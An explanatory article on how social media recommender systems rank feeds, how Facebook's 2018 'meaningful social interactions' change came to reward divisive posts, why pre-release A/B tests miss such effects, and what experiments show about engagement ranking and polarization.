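# Responding to recommender systems found, after release, to amplify polarizing content

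## How feeds are ranked, and what amplifying polarizing content means

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts or videos each user of a platform sees. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) all run one. On most of these services it has largely replaced the chronological feed, which listed posts from followed accounts, newest first. The companies revise their systems constantly, usually testing a revision on a sample of users before giving it to everyone. Sometimes a revision passes its tests, but the company or an outsider later finds that it gives extra exposure to posts that set political or social groups against each other. Facebook's 2018 change to its feed is the best-known case. Whoever has to respond needs to know what a ranking system computes in order to work out whether the finding is real, how large the effect is, whether to undo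 the change, what to put in its place and whom to tell.

### From candidate posts to a feed

The large platforms' systems are much more alike than different, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. X is the most convenient example because it has published much of its code.

Scoring every post on a platform would take too long, so a fast first step narrows the field to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. In its public description of the "For You" feed, X (2026) says the candidates are recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from strangers that a model selects because they resemble what the user has reacted to before. The system then removes duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts containing words the user has muted.

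For each remaining post, a second model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions. X's description lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author, muting the author and reporting the post. Engagement is the collective term for user actions such as likes, comments, shares and viewing time. The individual predictions are rough. According to the Knight essay, a user on most platforms engages with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts. Across millions of users, the predictions are still accurate enough to steer attention.

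The system then combines the predictions into one number:

score = w1·p1 + w2·p2 + ... + wn·pn

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight, or number of points, that the company gives that action. A feed's ranking objective is the quantity it is built to maximise, and on most platforms it is a weighted sum of this kind. X published its working weights in August 2026. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, for a Russian security news site, that a like counted 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234. These weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a very large weight it would barely affect the score.

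A calculation with X's weights and invented probabilities shows how hostile posts can rank higher. Suppose two posts compete for one slot. For a friend's holiday photo, the model predicts a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.001% chance of a report. For a post mocking the other party's voters, it predicts a 4% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply and a 0.02% chance of a report.

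- Photo: 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 − 234 × 0.00001 = 0.098
- Mocking post: 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.05 − 234 × 0.0002 = 0.223

The mocking post gets the slot, although no engineer wrote a rule favouring mockery. If the company cut the reply weight from 5 to 1, the photo would get the slot instead, with a score of 0.058 to the mocking post's 0.023. These numbers are invented, but they follow a pattern that researchers have observed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which sensational, moralizing or hostile posts drew more engagement than other posts.

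The sum alone rarely determines what a user sees. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author and multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. After ranking, a separate filter removes spam, gore and other material that breaks the rules, and some labels keep a post visible to the author's followers but stop it from being recommended to non-followers. Lowering a post's rank without removing it is called demotion, and its effect on reach can be hard to predict. In a simulation in the Knight essay, making users 10% less likely to see a post hardly changed how far it spread through a network, while making them 20% less likely to see it reduced its reach tenfold.

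### Who sets the weights, and how a change reaches users

People choose the weights applied to the probabilities that machine learning models produce. Facebook's 2018 formula had the same structure, with staff assigning points to each type of interaction by hand. According to another Knight First Amendment Institute essay, companies tune feeds towards longer sessions, more engagement and more return visits because they can sell that attention to advertisers.

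The weights also change often. In July 2026, X began favouring posts from people who follow each other, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*. It did so by raising the reply weight for such posts from 5 to 20, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from late 2026, Mick reported that the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72. The weight of a like had meanwhile risen from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty measured in likes shrank from about 86 to about 79. Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the order of posts unchanged. A reviewer who looks at one weight alone can therefore get the direction of a change wrong.

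Companies normally try out a change with an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users the new version and compares them with users who keep the old one. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be otherwise alike, so a difference larger than chance would produce is evidence of the new version's effect. If the chosen measures look good, the company releases the change in steps, perhaps to 5% of users, then 25%, then everyone, and watches for faults along the way.

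An A/B test of a week or two will miss slow effects. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a ranking change. To catch such slow effects, a company can keep a holdout, a random group of users who stay on the old version long after everyone else has moved to the new one. A company may also use the word for something else. By the blogger's account, X's code contains a "holdout" that withholds particular posts from particular viewers, and it is set to zero by default. Even if it were switched on, every user would still get the new ranking for most of what they see, so it could not show how that ranking changes people over months.

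Both methods are also subject to interference, which occurs when one user's treatment affects other users. If new weights lead one person to share angrier posts, friends in the comparison group see those posts too, and the measured difference between the groups no longer equals the effect of a full release.

### Amplification depends on the baseline

Amplification is the extra exposure a kind of content gets from a ranking system compared with a stated baseline. Without the baseline the word has no definite meaning. Suppose that, after a ranking change, 20 of every 100 posts that users see are hostile political posts. The same users could have seen other feeds, and in this invented case the comparison comes out as follows:

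| Baseline | Hostile posts per 100 | Amplification by the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed of followed accounts | 10 | +100% |
| Previous version of the ranking | 16 | +25% |
| The same candidate posts in random order | 25 | −20% |

All three figures are correct. The system doubles exposure to hostile posts compared with a chronological feed. Most of that increase predates the latest change, which raised exposure by a quarter over the previous version. The negative figure measures only the scoring step, which pushed down some of the many hostile posts from strangers that the candidate-gathering step had already pulled in. A company deciding whether to undo a release needs the comparison with the previous version. The comparison with a chronological feed shows the overall effect of ranking, though a chronological feed is not neutral, since it favours accounts that post often.

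The result can also depend on the period measured. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared two feeds using automated accounts with invented personas. On the first day, left-leaning content got 21.7% less exposure than in the baseline. Over the first week, the reduction was 6.2%, no longer distinguishable from zero. One possible reason is that the system uses browsing in one feed to personalize the other, which makes the two feeds more alike and shrinks any measured difference.

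Polarizing content here means posts that express or provoke hostility between political or social groups, whether or not they break a platform's rules. A post calling a tax plan's supporters vermin is polarizing, but a sharp argument against the plan is not. In practice, someone has to turn this definition into a classifier, a program that labels posts automatically. One of the feeds that Stray and colleagues tested, for instance, ranked posts lower if they scored high on insult, identity attack, moral outrage and alienation. A different list of attributes would give a different count of polarizing posts, and so a different amplification figure.

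### Content, hostility and opinions

In public debate about feeds, people often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that a system shows people more polarizing content, that people become more hostile to the other side, and that people change their views on issues. Researchers can settle the first with logs of what users saw. The other two require asking people, ideally in a randomized experiment. A feed can change one of these without changing the others. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that switching users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed shifted their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction but had no detectable effect on hostility between the parties.

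Researchers call that hostility affective polarization, and define it as the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. They usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, which asks respondents to rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), and subtract one rating from the other. Somebody who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55 points. The gap can narrow because people warm to their opponents or because they cool towards their own side, so it helps to look at the two ratings separately. Stray and colleagues put the average rise in the gap in the United States at about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades.

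Many studies report effects in standard deviations instead, so that results from different questions can be compared. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the thermometer gap has a standard deviation of 30 points in some population, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is a 3-point shift in the average. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, which Gauthier and colleagues found for political opinions, would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

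The two units do not always describe the same measurement. Stray and colleagues report falls of 1.5 points in the thermometer gap and 0.027 standard deviations in affective polarization. These figures can't be converted into each other because the second comes from an index that adds questions about being friends with supporters of the other party.

### Who can respond, and what each can see

The company has the most information, including the logs, the trained models, the weights and the results of its own tests. It is also the only party that can change the feed the same day. But it doesn't know what users think and feel unless it runs surveys.

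Outside researchers can study only part of a platform. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without X's cooperation. They paid users to stay on one of the two feeds X offered, and several hundred of those users installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Stray and colleagues used an extension to reorder feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, but it worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Neither team could observe what would happen if a whole platform changed at once.

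Outsiders can learn less from published ranking code than it might seem. When Twitter first released its formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* called this a big deal, but pointed out that boosting a post's score does not boost its reach by the same amount, and that only the company's own A/B tests could reveal the real effect. Researchers made a similar complaint about X's early 2026 release in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The August release supplied the missing weights but came with synthetic data, so outsiders can read the formula but can't calculate which posts real users saw. X is also piloting a tool that gives selected account holders a summary of the labels that may have limited their visibility over the past month.

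Auditors, regulators and courts can get a company's internal information only as far as the law allows. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks to society from a service's design or use, such as risks to elections or fundamental rights. These platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit and give the auditor access to the relevant data and premises. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA for these platforms, can demand documents and explanations of how an algorithm works, and can fine a company that breaks the law. A court sees the evidence the parties submit and whatever it orders them to disclose, often years after the disputed ranking change.

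## Why tests before release miss the effect: Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook rebuilt its feed around a measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The company had tested the change on samples of users, and after release most of the metrics it tracked improved. By the end of the year a Facebook researcher had asked in a memo whether the platform rewarded outrage, and by the following spring political parties in several countries had complained that the feed pushed them towards attacks. Outsiders know the case in detail because lawyers for Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to the US Congress and the securities regulator. The published extracts describe employees' views at length but include little of the test data behind them.

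### How Facebook chose the weights

Comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, and posts in which people wrote about their own lives had been declining for years. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation from September 2021, that people inside the company feared users might eventually leave. Its analysts suspected that video and other professional content was crowding out posts from friends, but they never settled on a cause. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg publicly gave a different reason for the change, citing research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with friends. He said he expected time spent on Facebook to go down.

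Both motives called for a feed that got friends talking, and Facebook's staff had to turn "meaningful" into numbers. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, CNN's account of the documents, quotes a December 2017 note in which staff asked how to set the weights rigorously "in a little over one month". They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used earlier experiments, in which some posts had received a few extra likes or comments, to predict how much more people would post. Staff learned about relationships and people's motivation to post from this work. As the researcher Jenna Burrell pointed out to Metz, the note mentions no survey about the content of the posts or comments.

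The resulting scale gave 1 point to a like, 5 to an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text, and 30 to a "significant" comment, message or reshare. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five distinct tokens, which are roughly words. An RSVP to an event earned 15 points according to Metz and 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz. Facebook could then multiply the total by a factor for how close the users were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

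To illustrate what the scale rewards, suppose that of every 100 people who see a family photo, 20 like it and one writes a significant comment. A post that provokes a political quarrel gets fewer responses, but of a different kind.

| Response per 100 viewers | Family photo | Provocation |
|---|---|---|
| Likes, at 1 point | 20 likes = 20 | 3 likes = 3 |
| Angry reactions, at 5 points | none | 4 reactions = 20 |
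| Significant comments, at 30 points | 1 comment = 30 | 4 comments = 120 |
| Plain reshares, at 5 points | none | 2 reshares = 10 |
| Total | 50 | 153 |

The photo drew 21 responses and the provocation 13, yet the provocation scored three times as many points. Most of its points came from comments, and a five-word comment counted the same whether it was an insult or congratulations. Giving angry reactions no points, as Facebook eventually did, would still leave the provocation with 133. The closeness factor only partly corrects this. If all the arguing were between strangers, the provocation would drop to about 46 points and lose narrowly to the photo, provided the photo's responses came from friends and counted in full. If the arguing were between members of the same group, the provocation would score 76.5 points and win.

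*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that a Facebook employee warned that the reaction weights, by favouring "controversial" posts, could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague answered, "It's possible." A spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook then ran three separate tests of the scale, at several strengths, on a subset of users, and that this was standard practice for any ranking change. Metz does not report how long the tests ran or what measures Facebook used to judge them. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change at the University of Massachusetts, thought a switch of this size needed "thousands of different ways of testing it". The spokeswoman disputed that the switch was so large, since the feed had already taken likes, comments and shares into account.

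### From release to discovery

The change worked by the company's own measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that tests in August 2018 showed a slower decline in comments and, for the most part, more people using Facebook each day. They say time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz, citing a November 2019 research note, reports that time spent looking at the feed rose during 2018, along with revenue. The two accounts may describe different measures or different periods. Users also benefited, because posts from close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and people found them more meaningful.

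The warnings came from several sources over about a year. In April 2018 Facebook found that the new objective was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. That summer its data scientists repeatedly surveyed users, many of whom felt that their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was spreading best. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about self-care and animals had trouble reaching users. Peretti had an interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher checked his claim and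 found in November that BuzzFeed links got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The researcher also looked at 13 other popular publishers and domains, and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

The best-known evidence is an internal report that two Facebook researchers wrote in April 2019. According to the report, the social media team of an unnamed Polish party estimated that the party's posts had shifted from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and attributed this to the ranking change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

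This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. A campaign team has reason to blame an algorithm for its own nastiness, and nobody compared the Polish party with a similar one that the change had not reached. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but that period followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which would have increased hostility under any ranking. The case for an effect rests more on the agreement between different kinds of evidence. Parties in several countries independently described the same incentive, the click data supported their account, and the points system would be expected to create that incentive.

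"Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal, adding that some partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames the 2018 change for polarization in general, but the internal memos made a narrower claim about which posts the feed rewarded and how publishers responded. Nothing in the published extracts measures whether users became more hostile to the other side. A year before the Journal's article, Rosen's *Investments to Fight Polarization* had listed the 2018 change among Facebook's efforts to reduce divisive news, because it favoured friends and family over publishers. Both descriptions could be true if users saw less news overall but a larger share of it was hostile.

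### Why the tests missed it

The simplest explanation is that Facebook was measuring the wrong things. It ranked the feed to increase MSI and also used MSI to judge the results. Showing 100 viewers the provocation instead of the family photo raises the score by 103 points, so a test judged on MSI would record the swap as an improvement. Figures for daily users or revenue might not show a problem either. To catch it, Facebook needed a separate count of hostile posts or a survey asking people what they thought of their feeds.

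Analysts could have done some of that work without a new experiment. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on toxic posts, misinformation and low-quality news. Users had been leaving angry reactions since 2016, so analysts could have looked for the same association before the launch, when their colleague raised the question.

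Tests are also short. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, set down what 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Social media companies may run a test for less than a week, and a survey of 13 organizations found that most tests lasted two weeks or less. The participants put the half-life of a ranking change's effect on daily use at around a month, meaning that half of the eventual effect has appeared by then. If the rest arrives along a simple exponential curve, the share visible after t days is

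1 − 2^(−t/30)

That gives 15% of the eventual effect after one week, 28% after two and 88% after 90 days. An eventual 2% change would be only 0.3% at the end of a one-week test, which random variation could easily hide. Nobody has established that hostility builds up at the same pace as daily use, but there is little reason to expect it to build up faster.

Occasionally a short test is wrong even about the direction of an effect. Facebook once sent some users only the few notifications they were most likely to find relevant. Use of the site fell at first, and a company following its usual routine would have dropped the idea, but the team continued the experiment for a year. Use gradually recovered and ended higher than in the comparison group, according to a post by the team quoted in the blog entry *Analytics at Meta* (2023).

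A second Facebook experiment is closer to the problem of harmful ranking. The company removed several quality controls, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

Such reversals are rare, as Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Microsoft found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. This is good evidence that short tests usually serve a company's commercial purposes. It is less reassuring about polarizing content, because the tests measured business outcomes and the workshop named changes to content quality as one of the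 few areas where reversals do occur. Companies also tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so the long experiments available for comparison are not a random sample.

A longer test would still have suffered from interference. Suppose that a new ranking by itself raises hostile posts in a user's feed from 16 to 18 per 100, and that users who see more of them share more, which adds another 2 once the whole platform has changed, for a full effect of 4. In a test on 1% of users, nearly all of a test user's friends still have the old ranking, so there is little extra sharing and the measured difference is 2. In a test on half of all users, the extra sharing reaches both groups, so the test group sees 19 hostile posts per 100 and the comparison group sees 17. The difference is still 2. The comparison group's rise from 16 to 17 is the only sign of the extra sharing, and analysts will miss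 it if they look only at the difference between the groups.

*The Price of Isolation* (2026) examines a related problem on short-video services, where creators in the test and comparison groups compete for the same viewers. One solution is to separate the groups, so that viewers see only creators in their own group. But in a small test, this leaves each viewer with a few percent of the creators and too few good videos to choose from. It would work even worse on a network of friends, because it would hide most of a person's friends.

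A small test also gave publishers no reason to change what they posted. Take a page with ten posts a week, five calm and five provocative, each reaching 100,000 people under the old ranking. The new ranking would cut a calm post's reach to 80,000 and raise a provocative one's to 120,000. With 1% of users in the test, the page's staff would see a reach of 99,800 for calm posts and 100,200 for provocative ones, a 0.4% gap they would never notice. After full release, the provocative posts would reach 50% more people than the calm ones. Suppose the page then responds as the Polish party reportedly did, by making eight of its ten posts provocative.

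| Whose feeds | Provocative posts published, out of ten | Provocative share of views of this page |
|---|---|---|
| All users, before the test | 5 | 50% |
| The 1% with the new ranking, during the test | 5 | 60% |
| All users with the new ranking, after release | 8 | 86% |
| A holdout kept on the old ranking, after release | 8 | 80% |

The test predicts a rise of 10 percentage points and the release produces one of 36. The test has correctly measured the effect of a new ranking on old posts. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, give the error a formal definition:

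Bias(ρ) = τexp(ρ) − τ*

Here ρ is the share of users in the test, τexp(ρ) is the effect the test measures, and τ* is the effect of giving the change to everyone and letting users, creators and the ranking models adjust. In the example, the bias is 10 − 36, or −26 points. Zheng and Zhao work at the games platform Roblox and are concerned with good changes that look too weak in tests. A thumbnail redesign there went through two successive releases. Each time, it had no significant effect in tests before release but a positive effect afterward, possibly because creators had made new images to suit it. Changes to the ranking objective also did consistently better after release than before. Zheng and Zhao don't report the sizes of these effects, and two kinds of change at one company can't show how common the bias is. But the same mechanism can equally make tests understate a change's harm.

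Facebook itself told publishers about the new incentive. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018), the company's announcement, warned that pages whose posts drew few reactions or comments could lose the most distribution. Facebook did say it would demote posts that begged for comments. Three weeks after the announcement, it told publishers in a webinar that a share was among the strongest signals, according to the notes of one attendee (Berke, 2018, *Facebook webinar re: January 2018 algorithm changes affecting news publishers*). An unannounced test on a sample of users could not have included the effect of that advice.

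Finally, an average over all users can hide a severe effect in one country. Suppose hostile posts double from 10 to 20 per 100 in a country with 1% of a platform's users and fall by 0.2 per 100 everywhere else. The worldwide average improves by about 0.1. Facebook's feed used one scoring system in more than 100 languages, while the survey behind the weights covered five countries. By the end of September 2018, the company had identified 11 countries where it would balance MSI with more video, after noticing that the change was making it lose users in India. Reactions also meant different things in different countries. An employee wrote in 2019 that people in Myanmar took a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult. The formula still gave it the same weight as every other reaction.

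If a company checks 100 countries separately at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about five will appear to show an effect even if there is none in any of them. In small countries, a 1% sample may also include too few people to detect a real effect. The company therefore has to decide before the test which countries are most at risk and include a larger share of their users.

### What better tests could catch

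Several of these gaps take little work to close. A company can count hostile posts in both groups, survey users during the test, and report results separately for high-risk countries and languages. European Union law now requires very large platforms to assess risks of this kind before they release a change likely to have a critical impact on those risks. If Facebook had asked users in the pre-launch tests the questions from its summer 2018 survey, it might have heard about worsening feeds before releasing the change to everyone.

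Zheng and Zhao suggest a stage in which half of users have the new version, so that analysts can see whether the effect grows with the size of the release. At that size, publishers would start to notice the difference in reach. In the example above, calm posts would reach 90,000 people and provocative ones 110,000. As with sharing between friends, analysts would have to watch for changes in the comparison group as well as the gap between the groups, but an election or a scandal during those weeks could cause the same changes.

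A holdout allows a longer test, but it doesn't capture how publishers adapt. Its members keep the old ranking while publishers write for the new one, so even the holdout's feeds are 80% provocative (last row of the table). Comparing them with everyone else's gives an effect of 6 points, when the true figure is 36. Facebook had a holdout from 2018, and *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a document about surveying its members. The limitation is industry-wide. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) describes experiments in which platforms kept some users on a largely chronological feed for months or years, but measured effects only on viewers, not on the people who produce posts.

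Releasing the change to everyone in one or two countries first would let local publishers adapt, and the company could compare the results with countries still on the old version. With so few countries, the comparison would be rough. The release would also expose a whole population to a suspected harm, which is hard to defend if an easier method could have revealed signs of it.

Simulation takes fewer resources. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) simulated a small news service and then tested the predictions on people. The service ranks ten articles about one event, published by outlets from far left to far right. Simulated users arrive one at a time, click on one article each, and may then like or share it. Each click adds 1 to the article's popularity, a like or share adds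 a bonus, and more popular articles move up the list for later users. A separate personalization setting controls how far the clicks of left-wing, centrist and right-wing users affect only their own group's list.

To make the simulated users realistic, the researchers observed 432 Americans choosing articles from randomly ordered lists. An article was about 9% more likely to get a click than the one just below it. People preferred outlets on their own side, and those with strong views were the most likely to say they would like or share what they had clicked on (nearly half, against 30–40% of moderates and centrists). In the simulations, raising either the bonus or the personalization shifted clicks towards more extreme articles. Active users with strong views pushed their favourites up the list, and milder users on the same side then clicked on the articles at the top.

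The team then ran the service with 1,534 real participants, comparing a neutral ranking with one that had full personalization and a bonus of 100. Under the personalized ranking, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, mostly at the expense of centrist news. Centrists' clicks did not change significantly. Across the eight combinations of topic and ranking, the simulated and observed levels of extremism had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

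That is encouraging for anyone who wants to screen a ranking change before release. A company could try hundreds of weightings and reject those that let its angriest users dominate the feed. But the human experiment compared two very different settings, and a bonus of 100 makes a click with a like or share count 101 times as much as a click alone. Most real ranking changes are much smaller, and we cannot tell from eight data points whether the model could detect one. The participants were also paid to choose exactly one article from each list, and the study measured what they clicked on, not how they felt about the other side.

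More elaborate simulated users would remove some of these limits. Automated accounts with invented personas, like those researchers have used to audit live feeds, could browse an unreleased version and record what it showed them, but they would still be a poor guide to whether a person comes away angrier. The supply of posts is harder to simulate. In the model of D'Ignazi and colleagues, the ten articles are fixed, and no outlet writes a nastier one after seeing which rank highest. Adding simulated publishers would require a rule for how quickly and how much they adapt, and the data for such a rule can come only from earlier releases. For Facebook's 2018 change, the published figure on adaptation is one Polish party's estimate of its own behaviour.

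## What experiments show about engagement ranking and polarization

Facebook's internal documents describe which posts the 2018 ranking rewarded, but not whether it made users more hostile to their political opponents. To test this kind of effect, researchers give some users a platform's own feed and others an alternative, usually a chronological one. On Facebook, Twitter and Bluesky, engagement ranking showed people more uncivil or hostile posts than a chronological feed did. But in experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X, researchers surveyed users weeks later and detected no difference between the groups in their general feelings about the two parties. One of these experiments, on X, did find a shift in political opinions.

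### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

University researchers and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, jointly ran the best-known experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta altered the feeds of consenting users from 24 September to 23 December, and the team surveyed these users before and after the vote. The lead academics had the final say on the analysis and took no money from Meta, which could not block publication.

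In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, while on Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Facebook's ranking had therefore been amplifying uncivil content and reducing untrustworthy content. Despite these changes, the study found no significant effect on affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge.

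Another experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, according to the science news service Scimex. Participants ended up knowing less about the news, and their polarization did not change significantly.

The third experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested the "echo chamber" theory that people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. For half of the 23,377 participants, Facebook demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. These sources supplied 36.2% of what those participants saw, compared with 53.7% for the other half. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, or in any of 272 results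 for subgroups.

The treatment changed exposure to hostility much less than exposure to like-minded sources. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15% of views to 2.81%, or about 1.2 fewer a day for someone who saw some 260 posts. The experiment is good evidence that echo chambers were not driving attitudes over those months, but weaker evidence about the effects of a ranking change that doubles the number of hostile posts.

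The three experiments estimated effects on affective polarization of less than 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about the same size (Cunningham 2023). Between 1978 and 2020 the average American's thermometer gap grew from about 25 points to 50, which Cunningham puts at 1.08 standard deviations. On that scale one standard deviation is about 23 points, so 0.03 is about 0.7 points, slightly more than an average year's growth. The experiments make it unlikely that a few weeks of Facebook's ranking widened the gap by as much as several years of average growth, but they could easily have missed an effect equal to six months of it.

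### The dispute over emergency changes

Facebook's normal ranking was in place for only part of those three months. Around the election, the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed, many of them meant to slow the spread of claims of voter fraud. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, even though the changes altered the feed used as the comparison.

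The letter's evidence came from a separate Meta dataset of how often users viewed links to news sites. After 3 November, untrustworthy outlets' share of those views fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's number by 24% throughout the study, that number would have been about 78 without them, and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%.

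This calculation probably overstates the correction. The changes were in place for only part of the study, and Jackson (2024) reports in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that Facebook withdrew several of them before the study ended. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues used outside ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted any post from a user with two or more reports against them. However, a surge of election misinformation in November could have hidden part of the drop.

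According to Jackson, the researchers stood by their process and results, and said they had cautioned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That reply is fair but incomplete, because readers couldn't learn from a general caveat that the ranking had changed during the experiment.

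The objection most weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects users from misinformation. It bears less directly on the finding about polarization, which Bagchi and colleagues did not test. If the emergency changes made the ranked feed calmer than usual, the comparison with a chronological feed would understate the normal ranking's effect on attitudes. This problem affects the other two experiments less, because both groups in each had a ranked feed and the emergency changes presumably reached them all. But those experiments also took place while Facebook's feed was unusually restrained.

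*Reply to González-Bailón et al*, a paper about the same collaboration, argues more broadly that academics who rely on a platform's own classifiers produce findings that others cannot replicate. Nyhan and colleagues, for example, used a Facebook classifier to decide which sources were like-minded. Experiments run without the company avoid this dependence but have fewer participants.

### Twitter in 2023: hostile posts that readers did not want

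Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter's ranking without the company's help in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Over two weeks in February 2023, their browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then judged the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

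Tweets from the ranked feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also said that political tweets from the ranked feed made them feel worse about the other side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). When the researchers had GPT-4 label the tweets instead, the results for content were similar.

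Participants also reported whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, they liked the ranked feed's tweets slightly more than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal tests had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the service. A company that judged the feed by time spent or average satisfaction would have missed that users preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed.

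Ranking tweets by what users wanted to see only partly solved the problem. The researchers re-sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets and kept the ten that the person most wanted. These were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because the ranking dropped tweets from the other side, including attacks on the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the reader's opponents stayed about the same, and readers felt no better about those opponents than after seeing the engagement feed. When the researchers broke ties in the ranking in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the share of like-minded content did not rise. The test used only about 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement, so it can't show how either method would work across a whole platform.

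The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users. More importantly, Milli and colleagues recorded each reaction just after the person read the tweet and did not measure whether anyone was more hostile a month later.

A newer study in the journal PNAS found a similar pattern on X. 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送"煽动愤怒情绪"的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how researchers from Stanford and elsewhere collected the feeds of 715 American users and surveyed their values. X's algorithm tended to show people posts that conflicted with those values. These posts made people angry enough to reply, and the system then showed them more. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the problem affected Democrats disproportionately. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the company had since cut recommendations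 of such content by an order of magnitude, so the study may not describe X's current feed.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

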